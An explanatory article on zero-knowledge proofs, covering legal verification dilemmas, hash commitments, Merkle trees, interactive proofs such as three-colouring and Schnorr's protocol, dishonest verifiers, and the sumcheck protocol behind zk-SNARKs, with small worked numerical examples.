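# Zero-knowledge proofs as a way to verify claims between parties that do not trust each other

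## Checking a claim without seeing what stands behind it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. It remained mostly theoretical for about three decades because the computations were too slow for complicated claims. Blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, gave it its first large practical use. On some of them, a user can show that a payment obeys the rules without revealing the payer, the payee or the amount. Researchers have also proposed such proofs for voting systems, tax audits and nuclear agreements, where one side needs to check a claim about records that the other has reasons to keep private.

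In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) describe a "verification dilemma", in which someone who needs to prove a fact must either reveal far more than the fact or reveal nothing and give up whatever the proof would have won. One of their examples is a lawsuit by a software firm that believes a rival has copied its program. To win, the firm must show what the rival took, and the rival may have to show its own code to deny it. Both programs are trade secrets, which keep their legal protection only while they stay secret. A plaintiff who discloses too much in a public filing and then loses the case has also lost the secret. These risks lead some firms with good claims not to sue and some defendants who copied nothing to pay to settle.

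A biology laboratory faces the same choice when an outsider asks what it makes, because the records that would show this also contain its unpublished work. An AI developer faces it too when someone asks how it trained a model. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has worked on such proofs, points out that the people who rely on a model often had no part in training it. The training data may also be confidential.

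### What "trust" can mean

In disputes like these the word "trust" covers several different things, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

There is trust that the other side is honest. In 2011 New York City's medical examiner began using a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool, which analysed mixtures of DNA from crime scenes, in criminal cases. A state commission had approved it. The office refused to show defence lawyers the source code, or even to lend them a working copy for testing. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to reveal the code, and a defence expert found a function that discarded some data without telling the user. He argued that someone must have added it after the approval. Nobody needs to have lied for this to happen: Bamberger and colleagues note that experts disagree about which software changes are big enough to require a new validation,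 so an employee doing routine maintenance could make a serious one unawares. (They also think that the office had no good reason for its secrecy, which makes this a failure of oversight more than a true dilemma.)

A party that reveals information to support a claim must also trust the other side to keep it secret. TargetSmart, a political data firm, gave its proprietary code and client information to an investment firm that had expressed interest in a deal. According to TargetSmart's 2018 complaint, the investment firm was representing TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material to that competitor, in breach of a non-disclosure agreement. Whether or not the allegations are true, such an agreement lets the injured party sue for damages after a leak, if it can detect the leak and prove the harm. Even a recipient who honors the agreement still learns what the material reveals.

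The obvious solution to both problems is to have a third party examine the files and report back, but both sides have to trust that party to stay neutral, and it may not. When Calendar Research accused the ticket seller StubHub of taking its source code, the two sides gave confidential information to a neutral settlement expert. After the talks failed, StubHub tried to hire the same expert as its own witness, and the court had to disqualify him. Los Alamos gives the example of a notary, who could be impersonated, bribed or just distracted.

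Bamberger and colleagues suggest that the expert in a software case instead write a procedure for measuring how similar two programs are, without seeing either program himself. The parties would then prove to each other what the procedure yields on their secret code. Because the expert never sees the code, he cannot reveal its secrets to the other side. The parties still have to trust that his procedure measures the right thing, but both can read it, and they rely less on his discretion.

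### Prover, verifier, statement, witness

In a zero-knowledge proof, the *prover* makes a claim about secret information and the *verifier* checks the claim. The public claim is called the *statement*, and the secret information that makes it true is called the *witness*.

The statement "77 is the product of two prime numbers" has the pair 7 and 11 as its witness. A short public program can check the witness. It outputs 1 if both numbers are prime and their product is 77, and 0 otherwise. The prover must convince the verifier that it has an input for which this program would output 1, without revealing that input. Anyone can find the factors of 77, but a suitable pair of primes can remain secret when their product is several hundred digits long.

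*Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a higher-stakes example in which a researcher finds a flaw in a company's software. She may lose her reward if she explains the flaw, but the company may dismiss her claim if she doesn't. The statement to be proved is that some input to the program lets an attacker take control of it, and the witness is that input.

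In both examples a program decides whether the witness is good. The method requires such a program, so it can only prove claims that a program can check. To prove that its code is novel, a party must first restate the claim in a form such as "Our code scores below 0.2 on this similarity measure against each of these forty known programs", and the parties must agree on the measure, the threshold and the list. Bamberger and colleagues recommend this kind of translation for novelty and treat agreeing on a measure as the hard part.

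### Hash functions and commitments

Once the parties have a statement to prove, the verifier may still worry that the prover will change the secret data to suit it, for instance by editing the source code the night before the comparison. To prevent this, the prover publishes a *commitment* in advance, a short value that fixes the secret data without revealing it.

*Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023) compares a commitment to a locked opaque box. The prover locks a message in the box, gives the box to the verifier, and may later send the key. The box must be *hiding*, meaning the verifier learns nothing about the message before the key arrives, and *binding*, meaning the prover cannot open the same box to two different messages.

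The usual digital box is a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one letter of the input gives a very different output. SHA-256 is also useful here because nobody knows a practical way to work back from an output to an unpredictable input, or to find two inputs with the same output (a *collision*). Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs.

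Now let a laboratory commit to a yes-or-no answer, which it will open at the end of the year. Write H for the hash function. The simplest attempt is to publish

c = H("yes")

This commitment is binding, because the laboratory could switch to "no" later only if H("no") also equaled c, and it does not. But the commitment does not hide the answer. The verifier can compute H("yes") and H("no") and see which one equals c, without having to reverse the hash function.

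Longer secrets fail in the same way if they are predictable. A Brown University page on commitments describes someone who commits to a large number but is known to like friends' birthdays. A verifier who knows this has only a short list of numbers to try. The danger is therefore greatest for the kind of fact inspectors ask about, such as a date, a quantity or an entry from a published catalogue.

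The repair is to mix in a *salt*, a long random string r that the prover keeps to itself:

c = H("yes", r)

With a 256-bit salt, the verifier would have to try up to 2<sup>256</sup> salts for each of the two answers. To open the commitment, the laboratory sends "yes" and r, and the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with c. To cheat, the laboratory would need a salt r′ for which H("no", r′) also equals c, which would be a collision. Every commitment needs a fresh salt, because if the laboratory used one salt for ten answers, opening one would let the verifier work out the other nine.

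Rotem bounds the chance that each attack succeeds when the salt and the hash output are both λ bits long and the attacker computes at most q hashes. The attacker's chance of telling "yes" from "no" exceeds one half by at most q/(2<sup>λ</sup> − q), and a cheating prover's chance of finding two openings is at most (q² + 1)/2<sup>λ</sup>. For λ = 256 and q = 2<sup>80</sup>, an enormous number of hashes, these bounds are about 2<sup>−176</sup> and 2<sup>−96</sup>. Binding is the weaker of the two guarantees because a cheating prover may look for a match between any two of its attempts, which produces the squared term, while the verifier has to hit one particular salt.

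The figures depend on treating the hash function as perfectly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model. Rotem acknowledges that the step from there to a real hash function is a heuristic, but adds that as of 2023 nobody had broken a natural scheme with a proof in this model. No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so anyone who relies on one must assume some limit on what the other side can compute.

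### One item out of many

A single hash can commit to a whole archive, but opening that commitment means handing over the whole archive. Ralph Merkle solved this with the *Merkle tree*, which he described in a patent, *Method of providing digital signatures*. To save storage, he wanted a receiver checking signatures to keep one short value instead of a long list of values. He added in the patent that the method works for one item in any list.

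Take eight records, Y<sub>1</sub> to Y<sub>8</sub>, for instance eight files of source code. The prover hashes each record to get the leaves of the tree, h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>8</sub>. It then hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, which gives four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two into one. That single value is the *root*, and the prover publishes it. Later the verifier asks for the fifth record. The prover sends Y<sub>5</sub> and three hashes: h<sub>6</sub>, the combined hash h<sub>7–8</sub>, and the combined hash h<sub>1–4</sub>. The verifier climbs from the record to the root:

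1. h<sub>5</sub> = H(Y<sub>5</sub>)
2. h<sub>5–6</sub> = H(h<sub>5</sub>, h<sub>6</sub>)
3. h<sub>5–8</sub> = H(h<sub>5–6</sub>, h<sub>7–8</sub>)
4. h<sub>1–8</sub> = H(h<sub>1–4</sub>, h<sub>5–8</sub>)

If the last value equals the published root, Y<sub>5</sub> is the record the prover committed to in that position. To substitute a different record, the prover would need a hash collision somewhere on the path to the root.

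The check needs one supplied hash for each level of the tree, so the number of hashes grows very slowly as records are added. Eight records take three hashes, because 2³ = 8. About a million records take twenty, which at 32 bytes each is 640 bytes. The method has stayed in use for decades because it needs so little data. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates*, an internet draft of July 2026, would build it into the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

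To check Y<sub>5</sub>, the verifier received h<sub>6</sub>, the plain hash of the neighbouring record. If Y<sub>6</sub> is a yes-or-no answer, the verifier can guess it from h<sub>6</sub>, although nobody meant to disclose it. Here too, a prover who wants to keep the other records private must salt every leaf separately.

### What a closed box cannot show

A commitment fixes data but proves nothing about them until someone opens it. The laboratory's c looks the same whether the answer inside is "yes", "no" or a string of nonsense, and nothing in the mathematics compels the laboratory to open it. Opening it settles the matter but shows the verifier the data, which the prover wanted to avoid. That is acceptable when the data only need to stay secret for a while. Los Alamos gives the example of children racing to find a figure in a crowded picture, who write down the answer and show it when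 the game is over. Source code and patient records stay sensitive for longer. A Merkle tree lets the prover open one record out of a million, but many disputed claims concern the whole collection, for example that no record in it has a certain property, and one opened record cannot establish that.

Bamberger and colleagues describe a case in which a company says that a competitor stole its customer list. The company commits to its own list without revealing it, the competitor discloses its list, and the company announces that the two have 4,000 names in common (an illustrative figure). The commitment alone does not support that claim. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed list and the competitor's list share 4,000 records, using the company's list as the witness and without opening the commitment. It cannot show that the committed list is the one the company really uses to run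 its business. For that, Bamberger and colleagues rely on older means, such as outside auditors and court orders that carry a penalty for contempt.

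## What makes a proof zero-knowledge

Opening a commitment reveals the data, and ordinary proofs similarly reveal more than the truth of the claim. For example, the natural way to prove that a road map allows a round trip through every town exactly once is to show the route, which the verifier then knows too. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) set out to measure this extra information, and they found a proof that reveals none for one long-studied kind of claim in number theory.

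"The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems" replaces the written proof with an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier, who tosses coins to decide what to ask. It compares a written proof to a book, whose author has to answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to a lesson in class, where the listeners can interrupt. Unlike a written proof, an interactive proof leaves a small chance that the verifier accepts a false claim.

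### Three conditions

Their definition of a proof has two conditions, which cryptographers now call completeness and soundness. Let n be the length of the statement.

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/n<sup>k</sup>.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/n<sup>k</sup>, whatever the prover does.

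Both must hold for every k once n is large enough, so the error has to shrink faster than any fixed power of n. Looser thresholds also work. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) requires only 2/3 and 1/3, because the parties can repeat the protocol many times and take the majority result, which makes both errors exponentially small.

The probability of error depends only on the verifier's own coin tosses. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier therefore does not have to trust the prover, or even know who it is. The verifier does have to trust its coins, because a prover that can predict the random numbers can prepare for the questions, and the proof is then no longer sound.

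The third condition, zero knowledge, was harder to define because it required deciding what it means to learn nothing from a conversation. Suppose the prover sends a hundred random bits. The verifier receives information but no knowledge, because it could have produced such bits itself by tossing coins. On this view, a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the verifier could not have done itself. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could invent the same conversations himself, with the same probabilities, he has no reason to call.

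The formal definition uses a *simulator*, an efficient program that gets the statement but not the witness and never interacts with the prover. "Efficient" means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient strategy the verifier might follow, honest or dishonest, there is a simulator that forges conversations no efficient test can tell from real ones. If the verifier could have forged the transcript alone, the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true.

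Zero knowledge is one end of a scale that measures how much a verifier can learn from a proof. A verifier who could produce a faithful transcript of the conversation without the prover's help only one time in four might learn something from the real conversation, but at most two bits.

### Three colours and locked boxes

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, built a protocol of this kind for a puzzle about graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. It is three-colourable if each point can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Anyone can check a proposed colouring quickly, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding a valid colouring of every large three-colourable graph. The statement is "this graph is three-colourable", and the witness is a valid colouring.

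They describe the protocol first with physical boxes and then replace the boxes with commitments. One round goes as follows:

1. The prover swaps the three colours of its colouring at random. All red points might become blue, all blue points green and all green points red. It puts the new colour of each point in a separate locked box marked with the point's number, and sends the verifier all the boxes without the keys.
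2. The verifier picks one edge at random and names it.
3. The prover sends the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier opens them and checks that they hold two different colours out of the three. If they do not, it rejects.

The next round starts with a fresh swap and fresh boxes.

An honest prover passes every time. If a graph with 100 edges has no valid colouring, at least one edge must fail the check whatever the prover puts in the boxes, and the verifier picks a bad edge with probability at least 1/100. A cheating prover therefore survives one round with probability at most 0.99. After 100 rounds, this limit is still about 0.37, which is too high to be convincing. After 1,000 rounds it is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe as many rounds as the square of the number of edges, here 10,000, which reduces the limit to below 10<sup>−43</sup>.

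The calculation holds only if the boxes are binding, since a prover who could change a colour after hearing the edge would always pass. To keep the colouring secret, the boxes must also be hiding, and the prover must swap the colours afresh each round. Otherwise, the verifier could name a different edge each round and learn the complete colouring within 100 rounds. The swap prevents this because each round shows the verifier only a random pair of different colours, unrelated to those in the next round.

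To show that the verifier learns nothing, Goldreich and colleagues construct the simulator. It guesses which edge the verifier will pick, puts two random different colours in the boxes at that edge's ends, and puts a zero in every other box. Then it runs the verifier's program. If the program picks the guessed edge, the simulator opens the two boxes and keeps the round. If not, it erases the round, rewinds the program and tries again. The program cannot see into the boxes, so its choice cannot depend on the guess in any noticeable way, and roughly one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Forging 1,000 rounds therefore takes about 100,000 attempts, which a computer can do quickly.

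A live exchange can convince the verifier even though anybody can forge a record of one. The live prover must hand over its boxes before the verifier chooses an edge, and it gets only one try, whereas a forger can choose the edge first, then fill the boxes, and throw away the rounds that go wrong.

### From one puzzle to every checkable claim

The three-colouring protocol matters because it can be used to prove any true claim whose witness a program can check efficiently, such as the claim about the software flaw in the previous section. Computer scientists call this class of claims *NP*. Three-colouring is *NP-complete*, which means that an efficient procedure can turn any claim in NP into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the claim is true.

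The standard method first rewrites the checking program as a long logical formula that some choice of true and false values satisfies exactly when a valid witness exists. It then turns the formula into a graph. Three points in a triangle must take three different colours, which can stand for "true", "false" and "neither". If two more points are joined to each other and to the "neither" point, one must be "true" and the other "false", so they can represent a variable and its opposite. Each further cluster of points has a valid colouring only if a particular part of the formula holds.

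The same recipe turns the witness into a colouring of the graph, so a prover who already has the witness can run the protocol without extraordinary computing power. The protocol also needs a secure commitment scheme. Vadhan explains that such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all of cryptography assumes they do.

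This protocol is impractical for realistic programs, because writing out every step gives an enormous graph, and larger graphs need more rounds. With a million edges, the prover would need about ten million rounds to reach the confidence that 1,000 rounds give with a hundred edges, and it would have to send a box for every point in each round. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, but practical systems use other constructions.

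### Proving that one knows a secret

Schnorr's protocol is practical because it handles only one kind of claim. Damgård's *On Σ-protocols* (2010) uses it to introduce a family of three-message proofs. Orrù and Yun are now writing a specification of these proofs for internet software, *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (2026).

This example uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 23, the powers of g = 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then they repeat. So 2 has *order* 11, and exponents matter only modulo 11. The prover has a secret exponent x = 7 and has published y = 2<sup>7</sup> = 13. With numbers this small, anyone can find 7 by counting along the list. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to find the exponent on an ordinary computer.

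The prover wants to show that it knows x without revealing it:

1. It picks a random number r = 3 and sends t = 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge from 0 to 7, say 4.
3. The prover computes r + 4x = 3 + 28 = 31, which leaves 9 modulo 11, and sends the response 9.
4. The verifier checks that 2<sup>9</sup> equals t × y<sup>4</sup> modulo 23. The left side is 512, which leaves 6. On the right, 13<sup>4</sup> leaves 18, and 8 × 18 = 144 also leaves 6.

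The two sides are equal because 2<sup>r + 4x</sup> = 2<sup>r</sup> × (2<sup>x</sup>)<sup>4</sup>. The random r hides the secret x because the response is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, whatever x is.

The simulator works backwards, choosing the response and the challenge first, say 9 and 4. It computes 2<sup>9</sup> = 6 and 13<sup>4</sup> = 18 modulo 23, then solves t × 18 = 6 modulo 23 to get t = 8. This gives the same conversation as above, 8, 4, 9, without using the number 7. Eighty-eight conversations pass the check, one for each combination of eleven values of t and eight challenges. An honest prover with an honest verifier produces each of them with probability 1/88, and so does the simulator.

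A cheating prover can try the same trick live by guessing the challenge and choosing t to match, which works one time in eight. Challenges in real use are much longer, and one of 128 bits cuts the chance to 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>.

Damgård shows why the cheat can do no better. Suppose we stop the prover after it has sent t = 8, record its response to one challenge, then rewind it and give it another. It responds 9 to the challenge 4. It responds 6 to the challenge 2, because 3 + 14 = 17, which leaves 6 modulo 11. The responses differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, and r cancels out, so 2x must leave 3 modulo 11. Hence x = 7. Any prover that can meet two different challenges after the same t therefore has enough to compute the secret. This is also why a prover must never use the same r twice, since a verifier who sees both responses can compute x in the same way.

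### True claims and known witnesses

In Schnorr's example, the verifier can confirm that x exists by checking that 13 has order 11, which means some power of 2 must equal it. A proof of the statement "there is an exponent x with 2<sup>x</sup> = 13" would therefore tell the verifier nothing new, because the verifier wants to know whether the prover knows x.

It is hard to define what it means for a computer to know something. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a machine that multiplies two primes, erases them and prints the product, and ask whether it still knows the factors. Looking for the factors in its memory would be too strict a test, since they may be there in a disguised form. They propose instead that a machine knows a secret if one can use the machine to compute the secret efficiently, a definition that Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich later made precise. The program that does this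 is called an *extractor*. Like the simulator, it may rewind the prover to an earlier state, which a real verifier cannot do.

Bellare and Goldreich's definition of a *proof of knowledge* uses a *knowledge error* κ, roughly the chance that a prover without the witness convinces the verifier. If a prover convinces the verifier with probability ε greater than κ, the extractor must find the witness in expected time at most n<sup>c</sup>/(ε − κ), for some constant c. Extraction is therefore faster when the prover succeeds more often. In the small example, κ is 1/8.

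Claims about committed data need proofs of knowledge, because an opening can exist without anyone knowing it. The laboratory in the earlier example committed to "yes" with a 256-bit salt, so there are as many possible salts as hash outputs. If the hash function behaves like a random one, the chance that some salt would open the same commitment to "no" is about 63 per cent. The statement "This commitment can be opened to 'no'" may therefore be true, and the verifier would learn nothing about the laboratory's records from a proof of it. But nobody can find such a salt, so a proof that the laboratory *knows* an opening to "no" would be real evidence of what it committed to.

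### What the claim itself gives away

Zero knowledge limits what the verifier learns beyond the truth of the statement, but the statement itself may reveal too much. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) proposes a system for settling confidential contracts on a public blockchain. A proof shows how far the parties fulfilled a hidden contract, and the system divides the money accordingly. The terms stay secret, but the buyer's and seller's public keys, the contract's value and the share fulfilled are visible. Anyone who can connect the keys to their owners therefore learns who did business, for how much, and how far the seller fell short, which a competitor might want to know more than the terms.

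Proving a short statement can be as damaging as proving a detailed one. A proof that a patient does not have a disease reveals only one bit of information, but the patient may have wanted to keep it private.

Several statements that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret together. Suppose a laboratory has committed to the number of vials it holds, somewhere between 0 and 1,023. It proves that the number is below 512, then that it is at least 256, and so on, halving the range each time. After ten proofs the verifier knows the exact number, although every proof was zero-knowledge. Refusing to prove a statement can reveal information too. Goldwasser and colleagues measure knowledge only when the statement is true. When it is false, the prover "gives up", and the definition does not limit what the verifier can infer from that. If a laboratory proves nine claims and declines to prove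 the tenth, the verifier can infer that the tenth is probably false.

Goldreich and colleagues show that their protocol gives a verifier with outside information nothing beyond what it could compute from that information and the true statement together. But the verifier may still be able to deduce a secret by combining the two. For example, if an inspector knows that a freezer holds one of two strains, a proof that it does not hold the first reveals that it holds the second. Cryptography cannot prevent this, so the parties have to decide in advance which claims the prover will prove, how many, and what the answers would reveal in combination.

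### Verifiers who break the rules

So far the verifier in Schnorr's protocol has picked its challenges at random, but a dishonest verifier may not. The danger is easiest to see in a protocol Vadhan describes for proving that two graphs differ in structure, not just in how their points are numbered. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, renumbers its points at random and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the structures differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess and is wrong half the time. An honest verifier learns only the result of its own coin toss. A dishonest verifier can instead send a third graph from elsewhere and learn which of the two it matches, which it may have had no way to work out itself.

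Goldwasser and colleagues found the same flaw in their own first example in 1985. They fixed it by requiring the verifier to show, before the prover replies, that it already knows the answer to its question. Such flaws are easy to miss. Goldreich and colleagues, discussing dishonest verifiers in another graph protocol, write that "we cannot really trust our intuition in such matters".

Schnorr's protocol has no known flaw of this kind, but there is no general proof that it is safe. Its simulator chooses the challenge before t. If a dishonest verifier computes its challenge from t by some complicated rule, the simulator can only guess the challenge and start again when it is wrong. This takes about eight tries with eight possible challenges, but is infeasible with 2<sup>128</sup>. Damgård therefore calls the protocol *honest-verifier* zero-knowledge and says that it is not known whether a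 clever verifier could steal the secret, perhaps after many runs. Long challenges improve soundness by stopping a cheating prover in one run, but they make secrecy harder to prove because they make simulation infeasible. The colouring protocol avoids the problem by using many short challenges, each of which a simulator can guess. Another remedy is to make the verifier commit to its challenges before the prover sends anything.

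Damgård also builds a stronger protocol from the weak one. The prover knows the secret exponent of only one of two public values and wants to hide which. For the value whose secret it lacks, it picks a challenge in advance and uses the simulator to forge a conversation. It then sends both values of t. The verifier sends one challenge, and the prover must answer using two challenges whose bitwise XOR equals it. Since the prover has already fixed one of these, the verifier's challenge determines the other, and the prover must use the secret it knows to respond to that one. The verifier sees two valid conversations, and Damgård proves that their distribution does not depend on which secret the prover has, whatever the verifier does. One of two laboratories could use this to show that a report comes from one of them without revealing which.

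### Evidence that does not travel

Showing a court or an ally the transcript of 1,000 rounds of the colouring protocol would do little to convince them. They know that a simulator could have written the same transcript, and they did not see the verifier choose the edges after receiving the boxes. Vadhan notes that a written proof is different because anyone with a copy can use it to convince someone else. Blum (1986) described this restriction in his title, *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*.

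A company that proves something to one customer may be glad that the customer cannot pass the evidence on. But an inspector who reports to thirty governments would have to ask each of them to send its own verifier or to trust the inspector. If many parties need to be convinced, the prover can instead use a one-message proof that anybody can check. *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) specifies a version of Schnorr's protocol that works this way.

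### How long the guarantees last

Soundness and zero knowledge can each be *statistical* or *computational*. A statistical guarantee holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, except with a tiny probability, while a computational guarantee holds only against an opponent who cannot solve certain hard problems in the time available. Cryptographers call a protocol with only computational soundness an *argument* instead of a proof. Liu and Green's definition of soundness is computational, since it considers only efficient cheating provers.

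In the colouring protocol, the commitments used as boxes determine whether soundness or secrecy holds against unlimited computing power. If the commitments are binding against unlimited power, soundness holds against any prover, but secrecy is only computational, because an observer who can break the commitments can open every box. If they instead hide their contents from unlimited power, secrecy is statistical, but a sufficiently powerful prover could cheat. No commitment scheme can be both binding and hiding against unlimited power. Results that Goldreich and colleagues cite also rule out any protocol with both guarantees for an NP-complete problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

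Computational soundness and computational secrecy are vulnerable for different lengths of time. To exploit computational soundness, a cheat must break the cryptography before the verifier decides whether to accept the proof. Someone who breaks it ten years later can forge new proofs but cannot change what was true when the old ones were made. Michael Dixon of Los Alamos National Laboratory says that an adversary who broke the encryption behind the short proofs he works on could forge proofs but would find no sensitive content inside. That reassurance applies only where the secrecy is statistical. With computational secrecy, an adversary can store today's transcript and wait for a faster computer or a better algorithm, so a party whose secrets must last for decades should prefer an argument with statistical zero knowledge.

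Even then, the public statement can itself reveal the secret, so it has to be checked separately. In Schnorr's protocol, the honest verifier's transcript reveals nothing about x to anyone, however much computing power they have. But y = 13 is public and determines x, so a large enough quantum computer could recover x from y alone.

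## Short proofs for any computation

Schnorr's protocol is fast but proves only one kind of claim. The colouring protocol can prove any checkable claim but needs enormous messages. A *zk-SNARK* avoids both limits. It is a zero-knowledge proof, sent in one message, that a party carried out a computation correctly. The name stands for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short and that checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation.

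*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as three algorithms. Key generation turns a description of the computation into two public keys. The prover uses one key, the public input and the witness to make a proof. The verifier uses the other key to accept or reject the proof without the witness.

### From a program to equations

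The parties must first rewrite the program as equations over a *finite field*, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The integers modulo a prime are the usual example.

Suppose a permit allows a laboratory fewer than eight vials of some strain, and the laboratory has committed to its count v. Modulo 97, "fewer than" has no natural meaning, because numbers wrap around: 60 + 60 leaves 23. The equations therefore involve three more secret numbers, which the prover supplies:

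- b<sub>0</sub>(b<sub>0</sub> − 1) = 0
- b<sub>1</sub>(b<sub>1</sub> − 1) = 0
- b<sub>2</sub>(b<sub>2</sub> − 1) = 0
- b<sub>0</sub> + 2b<sub>1</sub> + 4b<sub>2</sub> = v

Modulo a prime, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so each b must be 0 or 1, and v must lie between 0 and 7. A laboratory with five vials can solve the equations by setting the b values to 1, 0 and 1, but there is no solution for 50 vials.

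Other parts of a program need similar tricks. For an "if", the equations compute both branches, p and q, and a secret bit b selects one through bp + (1 − b)q. For a division, the prover supplies the quotient and an equation checks it by multiplication. A loop needs a separate copy of its equations for every pass. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that even a neural network's matrix multiplications become long lists of multiply-and-add equations. The witness then includes every intermediate value as well as the original secret.

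### Catching one wrong number among millions

Checking the equations one by one would take about as long as the computation and expose the witness. Proof systems instead encode the values as polynomials, because one wrong value changes a polynomial at almost every point.

Say the laboratory has four freezers, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, which hold 0, 1, 2 and 6 vials. The polynomial

g(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = 2x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>

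gives each count when x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are the digits of the freezer's number. For freezer 11 it gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. It also has values at points that match no freezer, such as g(5, 3) = 10 + 45 + 3 = 58.

If the laboratory changes the last count from 6 to 7, the polynomial becomes 2x<sub>1</sub> + 4x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>. The old and new polynomials differ by x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, which is zero modulo 97 at 193 of the 9,409 possible points. A verifier who compares the two polynomials at a random point therefore misses the change about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a verifier who opens one freezer at random.

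The verifier can also use randomness to check many equations at once. Each equation is first rearranged to have zero on the right, giving e<sub>1</sub> = 0, e<sub>2</sub> = 0, e<sub>3</sub> = 0 and so on. The verifier picks a random r, and the prover shows that e<sub>1</sub> + re<sub>2</sub> + r²e<sub>3</sub> + … = 0. If even one of m equations fails, this sum is a nonzero polynomial in r and equals zero for at most m − 1 values of r. With a million equations and a field of about 2<sup>256</sup> elements, the probability that the sum is still zero is below 2<sup>−236</sup>.

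### The sumcheck protocol

The combined equation is a very long sum, and so is each entry in a product of two large matrices. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check a sum of 2<sup>n</sup> terms in n short rounds.

The laboratory claims that its four freezers hold 9 vials in total, which means that the values of g over all 0/1 inputs add up to 9. Working modulo 97, the parties proceed as follows:

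1. The prover adds g(X, 0) and g(X, 1) and sends the result, 7X + 1.
2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9. It sends a random challenge, 5. Since 7 × 5 + 1 = 36, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
3. The prover sends g(5, X), which is 16X + 10.
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 26, add up to 36. It sends a second challenge, 3. Since 16 × 3 + 10 = 58, the prover's claim is now that g(5, 3) = 58.
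5. The verifier computes g(5, 3) directly, gets 58 and accepts.

Now suppose the laboratory falsely claims 10 vials. Its first message must have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 10, so it cannot send 7X + 1 but might send 8X + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, here X = 0, so only one of the 97 possible challenges would let the laboratory escape detection. With the challenge 5, it has to defend the value 41 when the true value is 36. It has one more chance of 1 in 97 in the second round, after which the verifier detects the lie by its own calculation. The laboratory therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 per cent.

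In general, this bound is the number of rounds times the highest degree of the prover's messages, divided by the size of the field. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. With messages of degree 2 and a field of 2<sup>256</sup> elements, the bound is 60/2<sup>256</sup>, or about 2<sup>−250</sup>. Some recent systems use 31-bit fields because computers handle them faster, but the bound would then rise to about 1 in 36 million. These systems therefore draw each challenge from a larger field, where each element is made up of several 31-bit numbers. Using four gives about 2<sup>124</sup> possible challenges.

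The *GKR protocol*, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, verifies a whole computation by arranging it in layers. One sumcheck reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the layer below, and further sumchecks repeat this step down to the input.

Sumcheck on its own is not zero-knowledge. From the message 7X + 1, the verifier can work out that freezers 00 and 01 hold one vial in total and the other two hold eight. *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Longfellow system prevents this leak. The prover commits to random numbers and adds them to its messages as masks. It then uses a second proof system, Ligero, to show that the unmasked messages would have convinced the verifier.

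### Committing to a polynomial

In the last step above, the verifier computed g(5, 3) itself. It cannot do this when g encodes secret data, and doing so would take too long if g encoded a billion values. The prover instead makes a *polynomial commitment* to g before the first round, and later proves that the committed polynomial equals 58 at (5, 3).

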